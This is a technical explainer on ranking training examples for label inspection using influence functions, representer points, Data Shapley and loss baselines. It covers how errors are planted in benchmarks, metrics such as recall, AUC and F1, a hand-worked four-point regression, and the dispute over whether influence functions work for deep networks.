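# Finding mislabelled training examples with influence functions, representer points and Data Shapley

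## The task and how success is measured

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from training examples that each pair some features (such as the columns of a table row or the pixels of an image) with a label such as "fraud" or "not fraud". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions agree with the labels about as well as the model allows. In most sizeable datasets, some of the labels are wrong. *Benchmarking machine learning methods for the identification of mislabeled data* (Nazaretyan, Leser and Kircher, 2025) lists the common causes: weakly defined classes, labels whose meaning shifts, unsuitable annotators and ambiguous guidelines. Checking every row by hand would catch most of the errors, but few people can do that for a table of fifty thousand rows, so the task is to decide which rows to check first.

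Influence functions, representer points and Data Shapley have other uses, but each gives every training example a score that can set the order for inspecting labels. Influence functions, which date from 1970s statistics and were taken up by machine-learning researchers in 2017, estimate how the fitted model would change if one training example carried slightly more or less weight. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) rewrites each prediction of a network as a weighted sum over the training examples, and an example's weight can serve as its score. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) presents Data Shapley, which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players, treating the model's performance as the payoff and the training examples as the players.

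When an example's features determine its class, the example is mislabelled if its recorded label differs from the true one. Often the features don't determine the class, which makes mislabelling harder to define. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) considers a case where 99% of rows with certain features belong to one class and 1% to another, and asks whether a row from the 1% is an error. It counts an example as mislabelled when the true probability of its recorded label, given its features, falls below a chosen threshold. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so every detection method uses a stand-in for them. Benchmarks avoid this problem because experimenters start with labels they trust, change some on purpose and record which ones they changed. The mislabelled examples are then the ones with changed labels, and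 the noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimise the average loss, where the loss on each example grows as the prediction moves away from the recorded label. Wrong labels do harm because they count as much in that average as right ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that when a straight line is fitted by least squares, a single outlier can shift the fitted parameters arbitrarily far.

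Wrong labels also reduce the accuracy of larger models, though less sharply. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and their network's test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. Its accuracy on the training set was 99.6%, so it had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels. In the 2018 experiment by Yeh and colleagues, a logistic regression trained to distinguish cars from horses with 40% of the labels flipped was 55% accurate, barely better than chance.

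### Train, score, sort, inspect

The procedure is the same whichever score is used. A practitioner trains a model on the uncorrected data, computes a score for every training example, and sorts the examples from most to least suspicious. A person then checks the examples in that order, correcting wrong labels, until the time or money runs out. Finally, the practitioner trains the model again on the corrected data.

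The most suspicious examples have the highest scores under some methods and the lowest under others. Studies using influence functions usually rank examples by each one's effect on its own loss, largest first, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) still recommends that order for human inspection. For representer points, Yeh and colleagues also start with the largest weights, ignoring their sign. For Data Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou start with the least valuable examples.

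Deleting the suspicious rows would save the inspector's time, but it would also remove correct rows that merely look odd. George and colleagues warn that these rows tend to come from thinly covered regions, where losing data harms the model most. Inspection keeps them as long as the inspector is right. In experiments the inspector is always right, because a script restores the original label. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) assumes perfect correction so that differences between methods come only from which rows each one picks. Real inspectors will make some mistakes, so their results will be somewhat worse than these figures.

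The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. When training has fully converged, the gradients of all the examples and of any penalty on large parameters sum to zero, though the gradients of individual examples may still be large.

A validation set is a group of labelled examples kept out of training and used to measure the model. Data Shapley needs one because it scores examples by how much they add to measured performance. The self-directed scores from influence functions and representer points need only the training set. When a validation set is used, the quality of its labels matters. George and colleagues tuned automatic cleaning pipelines on noisy validation sets and got no improvement over training on all the data. The tuning mostly led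 to removing no examples, because the training and validation sets contained the same kind of errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), a later benchmark on the same tasks, uses a clean validation set, and sets aside 20% of the training data when a dataset lacks one. Pickler and colleagues used a noisy validation set, on the grounds that a clean one would itself require manual labelling. Results that depended on clean validation labels are weaker evidence for anyone who doesn't have them.

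The utility of a subset of the training data is the performance, usually validation accuracy, of a model trained on that subset alone. Ghorbani and Zou write it V(S) for a subset S. The most direct score built on it is leave-one-out, or LOO: remove one example, retrain, and record the change. In terms of utility the LOO value of example i is

V(D) − V(D without i),

where D is the full training set. The same idea works with loss in place of accuracy: retrain without the example and see how much the loss on some chosen example changes.

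LOO is easy to understand but slow to run, because it takes n + 1 trainings for n examples (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025, *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*). A table of 1,000 rows therefore takes 1,001 fits, which is quick for a small logistic regression but impractical for a large network. The accuracy version is also coarse. With 200 validation rows, accuracy moves in steps of half a percentage point, and removing one training row in a thousand usually changes no prediction, so many rows tie at zero. This may partly explain why LOO did reasonably well on logistic regression in Ghorbani and Zou's experiments but found errors about as slowly as random inspection on their two other models. Influence functions approximate the loss version of LOO without refitting. Data Shapley extends the accuracy version from the full training set to subsets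 of every size.

The training-loss baseline needs much less computation than any of these methods. It ranks examples for inspection by their training loss, highest first, which takes one trained model and no further computation. If the model fits most of the data well and one example badly, that example may be mislabelled. The baseline fails when the model has memorised the wrong labels, as the network of Pruthi and colleagues had, because the loss on those examples is then small. A more elaborate score has to beat this baseline to justify the extra computation.

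### How experimenters plant errors

A method's measured success depends heavily on which labels the experimenter changed, and to what. The most common choice is uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, where every label has the same probability ε of being flipped and is equally likely to become any of the wrong classes. With k classes, the probability of a flip to each wrong class is ε/(k − 1), which is 2% for ten classes and a noise rate of 18%.

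Methods of adding label noise can differ even when they have the same name. George and colleagues give each example a 30% chance of having its label replaced with one drawn at random from all the classes. In a two-class tabular dataset, about half of those draws return the original label, so only about 15% of labels actually change.

Class-dependent noise makes some confusions between classes more likely than others. The noise transition matrix gives the probability that an example of each true class is recorded under each label. Myrtakis and colleagues pick one class at random and change some of its labels to another class. Pairflip noise, the extreme form, gives all the mislabelled examples of a class the same wrong label.

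Pruthi and colleagues corrupted labels in a third way. They trained a model on the correct data, picked 10% of the training examples, and changed each label to the wrong class that the model scored highest. A picture of a cat might get the label "dog" but would rarely get "lorry". This imitates the mistakes a person might make, except that the examples are picked without regard to how confusing they are.

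Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, also choose which rows to mislabel. They fit a logistic regression and flip the labels of the rows where it gives the recorded label the lowest probability, at noise rates from 5% to 50%. They want to concentrate errors near the boundary between classes, where they expect real annotators to make mistakes.

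Uniform flips are the easiest to find. A randomly chosen wrong label usually contradicts the labels of similar examples, and the errors are spread too thinly across the classes to form a pattern the model can learn. Class-dependent errors, such as pairflips, do form a learnable pattern. Pickler and colleagues tested both kinds on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 20% of the labels wrong. When the number of examples inspected equalled the number of errors, the training-loss baseline missed 12.6% of the uniform flips and 49.3% of the pairflips. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where it missed 9.0% of the uniform flips and 13.3% of the pairflips.

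A rough calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a network has learned how often each confusion occurs but has not memorised individual labels. Under pairflip noise, it gives the partner class a probability of about 0.2, so a wrong label has a logarithmic loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.6. Under uniform noise with 100 classes, it gives any particular wrong class a probability of about 0.002, so a wrong label has a loss of 6.2. Many correctly labelled but difficult photographs have a loss above 1.6, but very few reach 6.2. Loss therefore separates uniform errors from difficult examples much better than it separates pairflip errors from them.

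Flips to the most plausible wrong class should fall in between, since by construction they have a lower loss than flips to a random wrong class. This distinction disappears on a two-class table because there is only one wrong label to choose. Which rows change and whether both classes are affected equally are what matter there.

Flips near the decision boundary can be even harder to detect, and the method Ali and colleagues use to choose them has a side effect on two-class tables. If the logistic regression already misclassifies more rows than the experimenter wants to flip, every selected row is one where the model preferred the other label, so the flip makes the label agree with the model. A score that looks for disagreement between model and label will tend to rate such rows as clean. Detection in their experiments generally improved as the noise rate rose. They attribute this to the larger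 number of errors to find, but the side effect could also explain it, because at higher noise rates a larger share of the flips falls on rows the model had classified correctly.

Most of the evidence on the three methods comes from planted errors, and much of that from uniform flips. Results on uniform flips may not carry over to other kinds of error, because George and colleagues found no clear correlation between a detector's performance on uniform noise and its performance on errors from imperfect labelling rules.

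### Precision, recall and the recovery curve

Suppose an experimenter flips 100 labels in a table of 1,000 rows, giving a noise rate of 10%. An inspector checks the top 100 rows of a ranking and finds 70 of the flipped labels. Precision is the share of inspected rows that are mislabelled, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. Recall is the share of all mislabelled rows that the inspector found, also 70 out of 100. The two are equal only because the inspector checked as many rows as there were errors. Checking 100 rows in random order would have found about 10 errors. Correcting the 70 labels leaves 30 errors and lowers the noise rate from 10% to 3%.

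Suppose the inspector continues to 200 rows and has found 85 errors in total. Recall has risen to 0.85 and precision has dropped to 0.425. The inspector checked about 1.4 rows per error found in the first hundred and nearly 7 in the second. Errors usually become less frequent further down a ranking, which is why a single number rarely describes it well.

The recovery curve plots the share of mislabelled examples found against the share of the training set inspected in score order. A random ranking gives the diagonal. A perfect ranking rises in a straight line and reaches 100% when the share inspected equals the noise rate. With the ranking above, inspecting 10% of the training set finds 70% of the mislabelled examples, and inspecting 20% finds 85%.

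Pickler and colleagues reduce the curve to one point. They inspect a share of the dataset equal to the noise rate and report the share of errors missed, which is 1 minus recall and comes to 30% in the example. This figure is hard to compare across noise rates, because the inspector checks more of the dataset when the noise rate is higher. A random ranking would miss 80% of errors at 20% noise and 50% at 50% noise. The training-loss baseline missed 12.6% of uniform flips on CIFAR-100 at 20% noise and 9.6% at 50% noise, so the lower figure does not by itself show a better ranking.

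AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a ranking without fixing the number of examples to inspect. It is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so it is 0.5 on average for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. AUC can be high even when the ranking is poor at the top, which is the only part most inspectors see. Suppose a ranking of the table's 1,000 rows puts 50 correct rows first, then all 100 flipped rows, then the other 850 correct rows. Each flipped row ranks above 850 of the 900 correct ones, so the AUC is 0.94, but an inspector who only has time to check the first 50 rows finds no flipped labels.

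F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Unlike AUC, it needs a cut-off between flagged and unflagged rows, and the choice of cut-off changes what a score means. Ali et al. and Myrtakis et al. flag as many rows as there are errors, which makes precision, recall and F1 identical. This cut-off depends on the true noise rate, which someone with a real dataset doesn't know.

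*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of data-scoring methods, instead uses a clustering algorithm to split the scores into two groups and flags the worse one. This rule can make useless scores look better than they are. Suppose 20% of the rows are mislabelled and random scores split the table in half. The flagged half has the same 20% error rate, so precision is 0.2, and it contains half of all the errors, so recall is 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.29, which matches the reported result for random scores on MiniBooNE, a table of particle-physics data, at that noise rate. Flagging every row would score higher, at 0.33. Random scores that flagged only 20% of the rows would have an F1 of 0.20, so an F1 of 0.3 can be worthless in one benchmark and a modest success in another.

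Nazaretyan and colleagues compared 20 methods on tabular data and found that most worked best at noise rates of around 20% to 30%. At those rates, the best methods found about 80% of the errors, with a precision between 0.58 and 0.65. In a table of 1,000 rows with 250 errors, such a method would flag about 310 to 345 rows to catch 200 of the errors. Across all the methods, average recall ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 and average precision from 0.16 to 0.55, so false alarms were the bigger problem.

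None of these measures shows whether the retrained model is better. Yeh and colleagues tracked both the share of errors found and test accuracy after correction and retraining. A higher share of errors found need not mean higher accuracy, because some errors do much more damage than others. George and colleagues found only a mild correlation between how well a detector ranked errors and how well a model performed when trained on data filtered by the detector's scores.

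### Four points on a line

To illustrate the scores, we can compute them by hand for a dataset of four training examples with a single feature x, at −2, −1, 1 and 2. The true label is −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x, but the example at x = 2 is mislabelled as −1.

The model predicts θ times x, where θ is its only parameter. Fitting minimises the mean of half the squared error plus a penalty that discourages large θ:

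¼ Σ ½(y − θx)² + 0.25θ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ(¼ Σx² + 0.5) = ¼ Σxy. The sum of x² is 10 and the sum of xy is 2, so 3θ = 0.5 and θ = 1/6. If the last point had its correct label, the sum of xy would be 6 and θ would be 1/2, so the one wrong label cuts the slope to a third of its correct value.

The table gives the residual (label minus prediction) and the loss (half the squared residual) for each point. The last column gives the LOO change in loss, which is how much the loss on a point rises when the model is refitted without it. The other three points keep their weight of one quarter each in the refit.

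| x | Recorded label | Prediction | Residual | Loss | LOO change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −0.333 | −0.667 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.167 | −0.833 | 0.347 | 0.066 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.347 | 0.066 |
| 2 | −1 (flipped) | 0.333 | −1.333 | 0.889 | 1.111 |

Refitting without the flipped point gives θ = 1/2. The prediction at x = 2 becomes 1, the residual against the recorded label becomes −2, and the loss rises from 0.889 to 2.

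The training-loss baseline and LOO both rank the flipped point first, so an inspector with time to check one row would find the error with either method. The correct point at x = −2 is the least suspicious of the four by training loss, but LOO ranks it second. This point lies far from zero and so has a strong effect on the slope, which LOO takes into account and training loss does not. Without it, the fit is a flat line, θ = 0.

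## Scoring examples with influence functions

Computing the LOO column for the four points took four extra fits. Influence functions estimate the same column from the single model already fitted. Instead of deleting an example, they consider a very small change in its weight, because calculus gives the exact rate at which the fitted parameters respond to such a change. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique to machine-learning models and tried it on mislabelled data.

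### From a change in weight to a score

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a labelled example z when the parameters are θ. Let R(θ) be the whole training objective, which is the average loss over the n training examples plus any penalty on large parameters, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. If one example z then receives a little extra weight ε, the objective becomes

R(θ) + εL(z, θ),

and its minimum moves to a new place, θ̂(ε). The gradient of the objective is zero at the minimum:

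∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the left side stays at zero as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is zero too. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to the parameters. Solving for the rate of change gives

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Extra weight on z pushes the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on z. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move, which is a long way in directions where the objective is nearly flat and barely at all in directions where it rises steeply.

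Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n. The formula then predicts that the parameters move by (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The last step turns this movement into a change in loss. By the chain rule, the loss on any example v changes at the rate

I(z, v) = −∇L(v, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

If I(z, v) is positive, extra weight on z raises the loss on v, so z harms the prediction on v. Deleting z changes the loss on v by about −I(z, v)/n.

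### Self-influence and influence on validation loss

Self-influence is the case where v and z are the same training example:

I(z, z) = −∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Self-influence needs no validation set. An example whose label matches those of similar examples would have a low loss even if the model had never trained on it, so its self-influence is small. A mislabelled example's label conflicts with those of similar examples, so its loss is kept down mainly by its own presence in the training set. Deleting it would raise its loss sharply, which means its self-influence is large.

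The sign of self-influence is easy to get wrong. When the objective has a single minimum and curves upward in every direction there, giving an example extra weight cannot raise the loss on that example, so self-influence in Koh and Liang's formula is never positive. The most suspicious examples have the most negative values, so examples should be ranked by absolute value, largest first. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* keeps the minus sign in its definition but recommends sorting in descending order, which, if implemented literally, puts the most suspicious examples at the bottom of the list.

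With a validation set, a practitioner can instead average ∇L(v, θ̂) over the validation examples and use that average in I(z, v). Positive values then indicate training examples that raise the validation loss, so the practitioner inspects the most positive ones first.

The four-point dataset illustrates both scores. The Hessian is a single number, ¼ × 10 + 0.5 = 3, and the gradient for each point is minus the residual times x. The last column of the table assumes one validation example at x = 2 with the correct label, +1.

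| x | Gradient | Size of self-influence | Predicted rise in own loss (size ÷ 4) | LOO change in loss | Influence on validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.333 | 0.593 | 0.148 | 0.278 | −0.593 |
| −1 | −0.833 | 0.231 | 0.058 | 0.066 | −0.370 |
| 1 | −0.833 | 0.231 | 0.058 | 0.066 | −0.370 |
| 2 (flipped) | 2.667 | 2.370 | 0.593 | 1.111 | +1.185 |

Self-influence ranks the points in the same order as LOO. Influence on validation loss also ranks the flipped point first, but it moves the correct point at x = −2 from second place to last, as the most helpful of the four. The rankings differ because self-influence measures only how strongly a point affects the model, while influence on validation loss also takes into account whether that effect raises or lowers the loss on the validation example.

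That advantage depends on the validation label. If the validation example were wrongly labelled −1, the flipped point would score −2.370 and look helpful, while all three correct points would score above zero and look harmful. One wrong label among hundreds has little effect because the score averages over the validation set, but the scores can miss errors that follow the same pattern in the training and validation sets.

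### Residual times leverage

For logistic regression, self-influence splits into two factors that are easy to interpret. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, so that 1 − p is the size of the residual. The gradient is the feature vector x multiplied by the residual, up to a sign, and the size of self-influence is therefore

(1 − p)² × xᵀH⁻¹x.

The first factor is the squared residual, which is large when the model's prediction is far from the label. The second is a leverage term, which is large when the example's features are unusual, because few other examples then constrain the model in that direction.

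Koh and Liang checked that the residual and the inverse Hessian both matter, using a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. When they dropped the residual from the formula for one test image, many training images with almost no influence appeared important. When they dropped the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

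The training-loss baseline uses only the model's disagreement with the label, and it scales that disagreement differently from self-influence. If a model gives one row's recorded label a probability of 5% and another's 1%, their training losses are 3.0 and 4.6, so the baseline scores the second row much higher. Self-influence uses their squared residuals, which are nearly equal at 0.90 and 0.98, so leverage will usually decide which row an inspector sees first. Among rows whose labels the model confidently contradicts, self-influence therefore sorts mostly by how unusual the features are. This is useful for fixing the errors that distort the model most, but less useful for finding as many errors as possible, because a wrong label in a crowded region of the data gets a modest score.

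A similar split holds well beyond logistic regression. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) proves that a training example's influence on the model's predictions equals its residual multiplied by how much those predictions would respond to a change in its label. An example that the model fits exactly therefore has zero influence, even if changing its label would change the predictions a lot. The identity also holds when an approximation replaces the Hessian, so no choice of approximation gives such an example nonzero influence.

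When a network memorises wrong labels, its residuals on those examples are close to zero. This makes the training-loss baseline less effective and also lowers the examples' self-influence. The response term may partly compensate, because the network's output usually has to change sharply near an example to fit a label that contradicts those around it. Self-influence can therefore rank a memorised error above an ordinary example with an equally small loss.

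### Why the estimate falls short of the refit

In the four-point dataset, deleting the flipped point moved θ from 0.167 to 0.5. The influence formula predicts a move of 2.667 / (4 × 3) = 0.222, to 0.389, which is in the right direction but only two-thirds of the actual distance.

The missing third arises because the influence formula uses the Hessian from before the deletion. Deleting a point removes both its gradient and its contribution to the Hessian. The flipped point contributes x²/4 = 1 to a Hessian of 3, so the Hessian after deletion is 2, but the formula still divides by 3.

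The share of the curvature that an example contributes is its statistical leverage, usually written h. It is 1/3 for the points at −2 and 2, and 1/12 for the points at −1 and 1. Dividing the predicted movement by 1 − h corrects for the lost curvature. Here, 0.222 / (2/3) = 0.333, which gives θ = 0.5. For logistic regression, h is the leverage term above multiplied by p(1 − p)/n.

The corrected estimate is equivalent to taking one Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the objective with the example removed. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) shows that for linear and logistic regression, the Newton-step estimate of the change in an example's own loss is exactly the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. For the flipped point, this raises the predicted change from 0.593 to 0.889. The actual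 change is 1.111, and the remaining gap arises because both estimates treat the loss on the point as a straight line when it is a curve.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested the same correction on five two-class problems with images, sounds and emails, using logistic regression on fixed features. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, refitted the model, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. Plain influence functions typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled version's predictions were close. They also added a mislabelled image to the training set, and plain influence functions again underestimated the effect of removing it.

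The leverage correction matters more when the data has many features relative to the number of examples. The leverages of all the examples add up to at most the number of parameters. A table with 1,000 rows and 20 features has an average leverage of about 0.02, so the correction changes a typical score by about 2%. Rubinstein and Hopkins used data with 4,137 emails and 3,294 features, which allows an average of up to 0.8, although a penalty on large parameters lowers it. They found that the plain and rescaled versions agreed when examples far outnumbered features or when the penalty was strong.

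Only the order of the scores matters when choosing which examples to inspect. Rescaling raises the scores of high-leverage examples the most, whether or not their labels are wrong, so a more accurate estimate of the leave-one-out (LOO) change does not necessarily help find more label errors.

Inspectors also usually correct a label instead of deleting the row, and the formula handles this case better. For a correction, Koh and Liang replace the gradient with the gradient under the new label minus the gradient under the old one. For the flipped point that difference is −4, so the predicted move is 4 / (4 × 3) = 0.333, which again puts θ at 0.5. No rescaling is needed this time, because changing a label doesn't change the curvature of a squared loss.

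### Computing the inverse Hessian

For a model with p parameters and n training examples, forming the Hessian takes on the order of np² operations and inverting it on the order of p³. A logistic regression on 1,000 rows and 20 features has 21 parameters, so the total is about 450,000 operations, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would take four terabytes to store at four bytes per entry.

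Larger models therefore require computing H⁻¹v for a given vector v without forming H. Koh and Liang describe two methods that do this using only Hessian-vector products, which software can compute directly in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

The first method, conjugate gradients, computes H⁻¹v by finding the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. An exact answer takes p steps, each requiring a pass over the whole training set, but far fewer steps often give a good approximation.

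Stochastic estimation, also known as LiSSA, uses the series

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

where I is the identity matrix. The series converges only if the curvature is small enough, so the user may first have to scale the loss down. The four-point Hessian of 3 is too large, but dividing it by 4 gives 0.75, and the series becomes 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, which approaches 1.333. Dividing by 4 again gives 1/3, the correct inverse. To save time, each step of the algorithm estimates the Hessian from one randomly chosen example or a small batch. Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps on a logistic regression with 55,000 digit images and got accurate estimates from fewer single-example steps than there were images. For deep networks, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* warns that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps and that the random sampling adds error. It favours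 EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but EK-FAC only has to work with two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000.

With conjugate gradients or LiSSA, self-influence takes much more computation than influence on validation loss. Influence on validation loss requires computing H⁻¹ times the average validation gradient once, then taking the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. Self-influence uses each example's own gradient on both sides of H⁻¹, so either method would have to run n times. An explicit inverse avoids this because it is computed once and reused for every example. For a linear model on tabular data, direct inversion is therefore the simplest choice and usually the fastest.

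If the objective is flat in some direction, the Hessian H has no inverse, and if it curves downwards, self-influence can have the wrong sign. Damping fixes both problems by adding a large enough constant λ to the diagonal of H. But as λ grows, differences in curvature between directions affect the ranking less, and the score approaches the squared length of the gradient divided by λ, which lacks the leverage information that the Hessian supplied.

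Using only the last layer of a network also makes the inversion practical. The earlier layers turn each input into a list of features, and the last layer is a logistic regression on those features. With 512 features and ten classes, it has 5,130 parameters, few enough to invert the Hessian directly.

Dorseuil and colleagues have some evidence that computing influence on the last layer alone loses little. They were studying privacy and wanted to find the examples an attacker could most easily recognise as part of the training set. Their reference attack uses 200 models and compares the loss on an example between those trained with it and those trained without it, so it tracks the real effect of including the example. On CIFAR-10, the top 5% of examples by last-layer influence contained 62% of the 1% most exposed to this attack, against 54% for the top 5% by training loss. Last-layer influence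 beat training loss in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model. Influence over the whole network was slower to compute and less accurate in the two cases where they tested it.

Language models may need a different choice of layer. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters on text-classification datasets with added label noise. The middle attention layers, which combine information from different words, gave the most useful scores for finding harmful examples. Earlier research had recommended the first layers.

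### The Enron spam test

Koh and Liang used Enron1, a collection of real emails marked as spam or not spam, to test inspecting training examples in order of self-influence. They trained a logistic regression on word counts from 4,147 emails and kept 1,035 for testing. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, about 415, and simulated an inspector who corrects every flipped label in the emails checked.

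Koh and Liang compared checking the emails in order of self-influence, in order of training loss and in random order. Self-influence found the flipped emails fastest, followed by training loss and then random order. Test accuracy after correction and retraining improved in the same sequence. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different emails flipped, and the recovery curves varied so little that the error bars are too small to see, so the lead over training loss did not depend on which labels they flipped. They published the results as curves, without recovery percentages.

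None of the three orders used test data, so the comparison with training loss is fair. But the conditions suited influence functions. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single minimum that training can reach, and uniform label flips are the easiest errors to find. Word counts also produce many rare features, so leverage varies widely between emails, and self-influence adds more information to the loss than it would on a table with a few columns whose values are all common.

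Rubinstein and Hopkins's email data came from the same source as Koh and Liang's and was almost the same size. Plain influence functions gave inaccurate estimates of the size of removal effects on Rubinstein and Hopkins's data, but produced the best inspection order of the three in Koh and Liang's test. A score can therefore be an inaccurate estimate of the leave-one-out (LOO) effect and still rank examples well.

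### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the parameters are exactly at a minimum of the objective, that the objective curves upwards in every direction, and that the change in the data is small. Penalised logistic regression meets the first two conditions, and deleting one row from a large table usually meets the third. Real neural networks tend not to meet the first two.

Koh and Liang considered models whose training stops early. The gradient of the objective is then not zero, so part of any further movement of the parameters comes from unfinished training. To a first approximation, that part is the same whichever example is deleted, and the influence formula captures the rest. They tested this on a small network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged on MNIST after 500,000 steps. With damping, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86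 across the 100 most influential training images.

Influence functions also require the loss to have second derivatives. The loss of a linear support vector machine has a sharp corner where these don't exist, and influence functions badly overestimated the effects of deleting training examples. When Koh and Liang computed influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose to 0.95. This fix doesn't work for decision trees, which need a variant called LeafInfluence.

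Koh, Ang and colleagues compared the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of examples in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. The two correlated strongly, even when the predicted sizes were far off. They found no theoretical guarantee of this correlation, so it seems to depend on properties that real datasets happen to have.

### The dispute over deep networks

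Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks and were much more pessimistic. For a given test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, deleted each in turn, and continued training from the fitted parameters. They then compared the actual ranking of the effects with the predicted ranking. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings for the test image with the highest loss. The correlation is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The networks are listed roughly from small to large, and weight decay is a penalty on large parameters.

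| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Agreement falls as the networks grow. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but three of the five on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Basu and colleagues saw the same pattern on Iris, a table of 150 flowers, where they could compute the Hessian exactly, so the difficulty of inverting a large Hessian isn't the only cause. With a tiny network, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without, and widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlation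 was below 0.15.

The ImageNet result also casts doubt on the measured effects used to judge influence estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes without deleting anything, the loss on one of their test images fell by 0.68. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of deleting one image in a million, so the "true" effects in that experiment were largely noise. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the fragility experiments with a similar concern, looking at how researchers validate influence estimates.

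*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) splits the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out (LOO) retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which come from the linear approximation and from inverting the Hessian imperfectly. For most of the networks tested, these were at least ten times smaller than the other three. Those three arise because LOO retraining starts from scratch, has no damping to keep the parameters near their old values, and keeps improving the fit to all the other examples. Influence functions include none of these effects, so Bae et al. argue that they fairly accurately estimate something other than the result of LOO retraining.

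Influence functions approximate a quantity called the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how a trained network's parameters would change if one example counted for less, while one penalty keeps the parameters near their current values and another does the same for the predictions on the training examples. With squared error, the second penalty is half the squared distance between the new and old predictions, so it doesn't depend on the labels. Before any example is down-weighted, the trained network minimises both penalties by construction, even if its training stopped early. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation for language models and used a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also reports that the original form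 of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the Bregman version as a response.

The new question is arguably as good as the old one for finding wrong labels. A mislabelled example should still stand out if its loss rises sharply when the network can adjust only locally. Bae and colleagues list detecting mislabelled examples among the uses that remain valid under their reinterpretation.

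*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a 2025 reply by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, keeps the idea of retraining but argues that an influence estimate should predict the change in a distribution of models rather than in a single model. Training a network twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so deleting an example changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. The paper describes leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". Deleting one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution so slightly that it takes many training runs to detect, and a comparison of single runs will show a low correlation even if the estimate is good.

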